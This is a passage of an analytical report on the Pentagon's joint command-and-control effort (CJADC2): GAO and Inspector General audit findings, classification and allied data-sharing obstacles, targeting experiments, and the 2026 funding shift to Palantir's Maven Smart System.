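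Ukraine is an imperfect guide. A soldier can pass on a drone's video with a phone, but a pilot can't fix the incompatible communication systems of an F-22 and an F-35 in the field. Someone has to settle that kind of problem years earlier, when the services design and buy the equipment. One clear advantage of the narrower scope is that a commander in the Pacific could tell fairly quickly whether it had worked.

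### The three questions in dispute

The team's chair thought coordination could align the services without control of their budgets, because disputes could go to people who did control the money. The working-group officials disagreed, and Hicks's dissatisfaction supports their view. The best test is whether JADC2 changed what the services bought.

A second dispute is over whether anyone can measure progress in an effort that has no single end state. The House Armed Services Committee asked for an inventory of JADC2 projects with costs, schedules and performance goals. Cook and colleagues thought the request treated JADC2 as a finite list of things to buy. The Pentagon was less consistent than they were in treating JADC2 as open-ended. Crall said the strategy had clarified the "end state", and the summary refers readers to the plan for several "end states". Even without a single end state,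 the department could measure progress by counting the systems that use a common standard or timing how long an aircraft's report takes to reach a ship. Cook and colleagues accept that progress can be measured and call for "meaningful metrics", but warn that the goals will keep changing.

Finally, the main obstacles may be outside the cross-functional team's control. Crall was confident about the technology but much less confident about the workforce, because the government, "even beyond DOD", had no good roadmap for recruiting and training the people it needed. In a later article, Clark and Patt named funding as the most significant roadblock. Several of the experts Cook and colleagues interviewed worried less about networks than about who would decide during a battle what an ally could see. The team could make recommendations on all of these, but Congress appropriates the money and allied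 governments decide what to share in return, so a single manager with a budget would face the same limits.

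## What audits and spending show

### Tasks on schedule, systems unidentified

The CFT had almost all of the plan's critical tasks on schedule in August 2022, yet five months later GAO found that the Pentagon had neither identified the systems that would contribute to JADC2 nor estimated its overall cost and schedule. The two are compatible because most of the published tasks call for documents, such as a roadmap or a catalog, which an office can finish on time before anyone has decided which radios and aircraft the effort covers. The CFT left that decision to a separate campaign plan, which it hoped to send to the deputy secretary by spring 2023, about a year after the department set the deadlines for JADC2.

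The CFT had tried to list JADC2 efforts. Its budget team counted any system with at least half of its planned funding related to command and control, including radios, datalinks, sensors and satellite communications. This rule is easy to apply but fits the concept badly. The F-35 collects a lot of data that other forces could use, but the rule would exclude it because most of its funding presumably goes to other things. CFT officials acknowledged that the list might miss efforts that contributed to JADC2. The military departments had also interpreted the definition of JADC2 differently in their submissions, so any total based on the list would be unreliable.

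Progress on the plan's tasks was also a poor guide to progress on equipment. By January 2023 the Air Force had allocated nearly $600 million to its Advanced Battle Management System and had delivered no new capability, which GAO attributed partly to repeated changes in the program's plans and management. The program is older than the strategy, so its problems can't all be due to the strategy. The program's first planned product was a communications system on a tanker aircraft that would relay data between F-35s and command centers. The Air Force had planned to connect the F-22 as well but dropped that plan, partly because it expected the F-22 to play a smaller role.

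The Pentagon took until October 2024, more than three years after Austin signed the strategy, to set out what a CJADC2 system should be able to do. The CFT's initial capabilities document, as GAO summarizes it, lists 12 functions in four groups of three:

- **Awareness:** process data from the military and the intelligence agencies, compare the people available with the people needed, and keep track of targets over time and across domains.
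- **Planning:** combine the actions of different forces for decision-makers, generate and choose courses of action, and fit plans to those of higher headquarters.
- **Direction:** distribute control and manage authorities such as rules of engagement, send orders that leave subordinates room to decide, and monitor the results.
- **Allies:** share data with partners, include their forces in recommended plans, and inform and direct those forces.

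By then officials had mostly dropped the effort's early slogan, "every sensor-to-every shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO that it was now widely seen as unrealistic and unhelpful. The 12 functions are a better target because a program manager can at least ask whether a system performs them, but they are still hard to measure. One is to "seamlessly and interoperably share data with allies and partners", and GAO's summary gives no number of allies or time limit. The document itself is partly classified and may be more exact.

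### What the combatant commands told GAO

GAO's April 2025 audit is the best public evidence on whether the strategy changed anyone's behavior. Over more than two years, the auditors reviewed classified and unclassified documents and interviewed officials from the services, the CFT, the CDAO and all 11 combatant commands. The commands' views are useful because they have to use in combat whatever the services buy. But GAO reports their answers with words like "several" and "some", so a reader can't tell how many commands made a given complaint.

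Several commands could not explain how their work fit into CJADC2 or contributed to it. Officials from the Air Force and some commands said that the CFT's documents had not changed how they thought about command and control capabilities. Those documents included the strategy, the plan and the reference architecture that the military departments were ordered to follow. CFT officials told GAO that the department expected to synchronize the effort mainly through the documents and regular meetings. Officials at Indo-Pacific Command, whose region includes China, wanted to know which efforts to prioritize among the many approaches to the same problems.

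Meanwhile the commands were building their own systems. Indo-Pacific Command had a network for sharing a picture of targets and planning strikes, Northern Command had AI-based software to support decisions, and Transportation Command had a logistics dashboard. Some of this variety is reasonable, since moving cargo and choosing targets are different jobs. But GAO objected that nobody could say how much any of these systems contributed to CJADC2, which counts against the CFT chair's view that the team had enough authority to keep the work aligned.

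GAO recommended that the defense secretary set up a framework to guide investments and track progress, find a way to share lessons from experiments, and assess and address the main obstacles. Margaret Palmieri, then acting head of the CDAO, agreed on the Pentagon's behalf with the last two recommendations and partly with the first. She argued that the secretary could already judge investments through "capability portfolio management", a process for reviewing related programs together. The department had held its first such review of CJADC2 in 2024 and planned two other kinds of review in 2025. GAO accepted that this approach could largely satisfy the first recommendation, but said the department had not fully implemented the process for CJADC2 and still needed clear guidance and a way to track progress.

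In July 2026 GAO still listed all three recommendations as open, meaning it had not confirmed enough action to close them. The department may have done more than GAO had verified.

### Obstacles beyond the team's reach

Command and control data is often highly classified because it can show where forces are and how the United States located them. Officials may also mark it "NOFORN", which bars sharing it with foreigners. GAO heard of one secret database that was critical to cooperation among the United States, Britain and Australia, but its NOFORN marking kept the British and Australians from seeing it. Such markings are difficult to change, even when officials agree that sharing would serve American interests. The military departments can classify data, but they can't arrange transfers between classification levels on that authority. Officials at the commands and the services said this caused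 some of the longest delays.

Putting several allies on one network also requires data-sharing agreements among the allies themselves, which better software cannot replace. In a hypothetical example from GAO, the United States has agreements with both Australia and Japan, but those two countries have none with each other. Officials at the combatant commands said that they could not then put both countries on the same network.

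The intelligence agencies are a third obstacle because they have their own data standards and security rules and often don't share their data with the wider department.

CJADC2's leaders told GAO that such problems were beyond their purview, and the officials GAO interviewed knew of nobody working on the classification problem. This supports the argument that the main obstacles lay outside the CFT's control, but it doesn't excuse the plan. Hicks, who signed it, outranked the team and could have made a senior official responsible for the department's own classification rules. The officials GAO interviewed were not aware that she had done so.

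### The inspection of the partner-sharing line

The DoD Office of Inspector General reached a similar conclusion about the fifth line of effort in July 2025. Its evaluators interviewed officials at Central, Indo-Pacific and European Commands who were responsible for sharing information with partners, and watched part of a demonstration with allied forces in North Carolina. They found that the Pentagon was making progress but still shared classified information with allies through many separate networks, which fell short of the strategy's ideal of full sharing among approved partners.

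The department has separate networks partly because of how it secures them. Most protect information by controlling who can enter the network, so each group of allies tends to need its own. Under the implementation plan's data-centric approach, each file would carry tags showing who may open it, and the system would check the user against the tags. One network could then serve many partners while giving each access only to the files it may open.

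The Pentagon chose the Secret and Below Releasable Environment, or SABRE, as its department-wide system for sharing information with allies. The Air Force is developing it to provide chat, email, file sharing, voice and video. Those services would let American and allied staffs confer, but on their own they would not automatically send an aircraft's track to an allied destroyer. The Air Force had not clearly defined what a complete SABRE would do. Program staff said, fairly, that such software was unlikely to have a clear finishing point, but as a result the evaluators could not determine how far SABRE would support the line of effort.

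The department also lacked a standard for the tags on partner networks. This gap is serious because tags can't protect data if two systems interpret them differently. A common set of tags was one of the first things the strategy called for, under its data line of effort, but the partner line of effort still lacked one four years later.

The office wrote in one passage that the plan's approach "may not comply" with the Pentagon's own current policies on sharing information with foreign partners, and in another that it does not comply. Redactions hide the details. The department apparently told its staff to carry out the approach without first changing the policies that conflicted with it.

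Officials fixed one problem during the evaluation. In March 2025, a department committee approved a standard method for assessing the risks of data-centric networks, replacing case-by-case judgments. Officials also agreed to define release standards for SABRE and set a tagging policy, but had finished neither when the office published its report.

### Results and forecasts from the experiments

The most concrete results came from the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE). Northern Command and NORAD once led the series, and the CDAO revived it in 2023. About every three months, participants work with live data on operational networks and try to solve a specific problem by combining existing data in new ways. Each event builds on the one before, and commands can adopt the tools that work. GAO counted 12 events by the time of its 2025 audit.

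In February 2024 Hicks credited the experiments with producing a first working version of CJADC2. "The minimum viable capability for CJADC2 is real and ready now," she said (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*). She called it fast and extremely reliable, but for security reasons would not say where it was or what it was for, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

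Central Command told GAO that after adopting tools demonstrated in a GIDE event, it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in its region in 24 hours. This is the command's own figure, and GAO doesn't give the starting number or the method behind it. The figure also doesn't show whether the command identified the targets correctly. GAO also reports that the CDAO connected two large data systems, which let planners see immediately whether a proposed operation would run into supply problems. Planners had previously collected that information from separate groups and combined it in documents and slides. Some of the other commands GAO interviewed had also adopted this tool.

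The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps runs a separate series, Scarlet Dragon. Its officials reported 62 software updates in ten months of a recent deployment. During another operation, its targeting team reportedly processed 55 targets a day. The officials believed that more advanced AI could raise this to 5,000 a day, but GAO describes no test that supports this forecast.

The 2021 and 2022 documents probably did not produce these results. They called for experiments, and the CDAO works on CJADC2 partly through GIDE. But the Corps set up its own series, and GAO found that the experiments lacked common guidance, principles and vocabulary. The organizations running them also had not shared their lessons widely. The documents probably gave the experiments some high-level support, but no public evidence links the tenfold increase to a task in the plan.

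### The money moves to Maven

In 2026 the Pentagon put a single commercial product, Palantir's Maven Smart System, at the center of CJADC2. The system combines satellite images, drone video, troop records and other information, and helps users find targets and plan operations. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands. By March 2026 all the commands were using it, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

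On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg directed the department to make Maven a program of record by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. In the memo, which DefenseScoop (2026) obtained, he wrote that the change would bring "stable funding" and allow development across the department. Public reporting through late November does not show whether the department met the deadline.

According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027*, the Pentagon requested more than $2 billion for its Mission Command Applications program for fiscal 2027, up from planned spending of about $103 million in 2025 and $240 million in 2026. The request included over $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven, and the Pentagon planned to request more than $1.9 billion a year for the program through 2031. The 2027 request for Maven alone exceeds the ceiling on Palantir's contract, which is nearly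 $1.3 billion through 2029, so the department would probably have to raise the ceiling or sign a new contract. The final amount depends on Congress.

Use of the Maven Smart System grew quickly during the war with Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior research and engineering official, as saying that Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, the office that runs Maven, said it had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available, and the figure doesn't show how many targets the forces would have hit without Maven or how many they misidentified. Stanley was more critical of logistics and questioned whether the supply chains could support a war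 lasting months or years.

Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* quotes Stanley as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that personnel used to analyze data. If so, Maven has reduced the need for personnel to switch between separate systems.

It is less clear who runs the Maven Smart System. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* reported in August that Army Col. Molly Solsbury had become director. Its sources cautioned that the Pentagon had disclosed very little about whether Maven was moving beyond "fragmented deployments". By November the CDAO had been renamed the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, cited an anonymous source who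 said Solsbury was no longer the director. The claim rests on that one source, but the Pentagon could have settled the matter and would not confirm who the director was.

Retired Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's first joint AI center, said that moving the CDAO out from under the deputy secretary in 2025 sent the message "This isn't a priority", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The 2027 budget request suggests that Maven, at least, is a priority.

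Reliance on Palantir worries some officials. Several organizations told GAO that the Pentagon could become locked in to certain vendors, unable to switch without great cost or disruption. They had seen the CDAO use one contractor's AI software in its experiments, though GAO doesn't name the product. Stanley prefers to pay for a license and leave development to the company, which saves the Pentagon work but gives it less control over the software.

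The department has some protection against dependence on Palantir. A Marine Corps message describes Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated, with data and interfaces that belong to the department (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Owning the data would make it easier to leave Palantir, but the department would still have to rebuild its workflows and retrain more than 100,000 users. The 2027 request also includes money for other companies to build applications on Maven, though those companies would then depend on Maven too.

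### A program of record after all

The implementation plan and CFT briefings from 2020 to 2024 rejected treating JADC2 as a program of record, but the 2027 budget documents describe the "transition of Joint C2 from rapidly deployed product to program of record".

A defender of the plan could reply that it ruled out a single program for all of JADC2 but left room for programs within it. Maven also serves the strategy's aims, particularly making sense of data. But its method is different, because a central office buys a common product for the services instead of leaving them to build to common standards. On 1 October 2026 the Marine Corps extended Maven accounts, under a software license, to authorized personnel at every level. This is better evidence of a service aligning with the joint effort than anything GAO found in 2025.

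The new method covers only part of the problem. Maven can show a carrier group's staff an aircraft's track once the data arrives, but the aircraft still needs a radio that can reach the ship, and the services still buy the radios. The budget request includes $60 million for a virtual operations center for users whose connections are too poor to rely on cloud software. The department still depends on the overlay for the equipment in ships and aircraft and for much of the work with allies.

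It is unclear whether the CFT still exists to coordinate that work. In March 2025 the Pentagon proposed using the team to collect lessons from experiments. In July 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General described it as active and said the Joint Staff reported to it on the plan's tasks. The 2026 accounts of the Maven memo, the budget and the CDAO's reorganization do not mention it. The team may have continued without publicity, or the portfolio reviews and the Maven office may have taken over its work.
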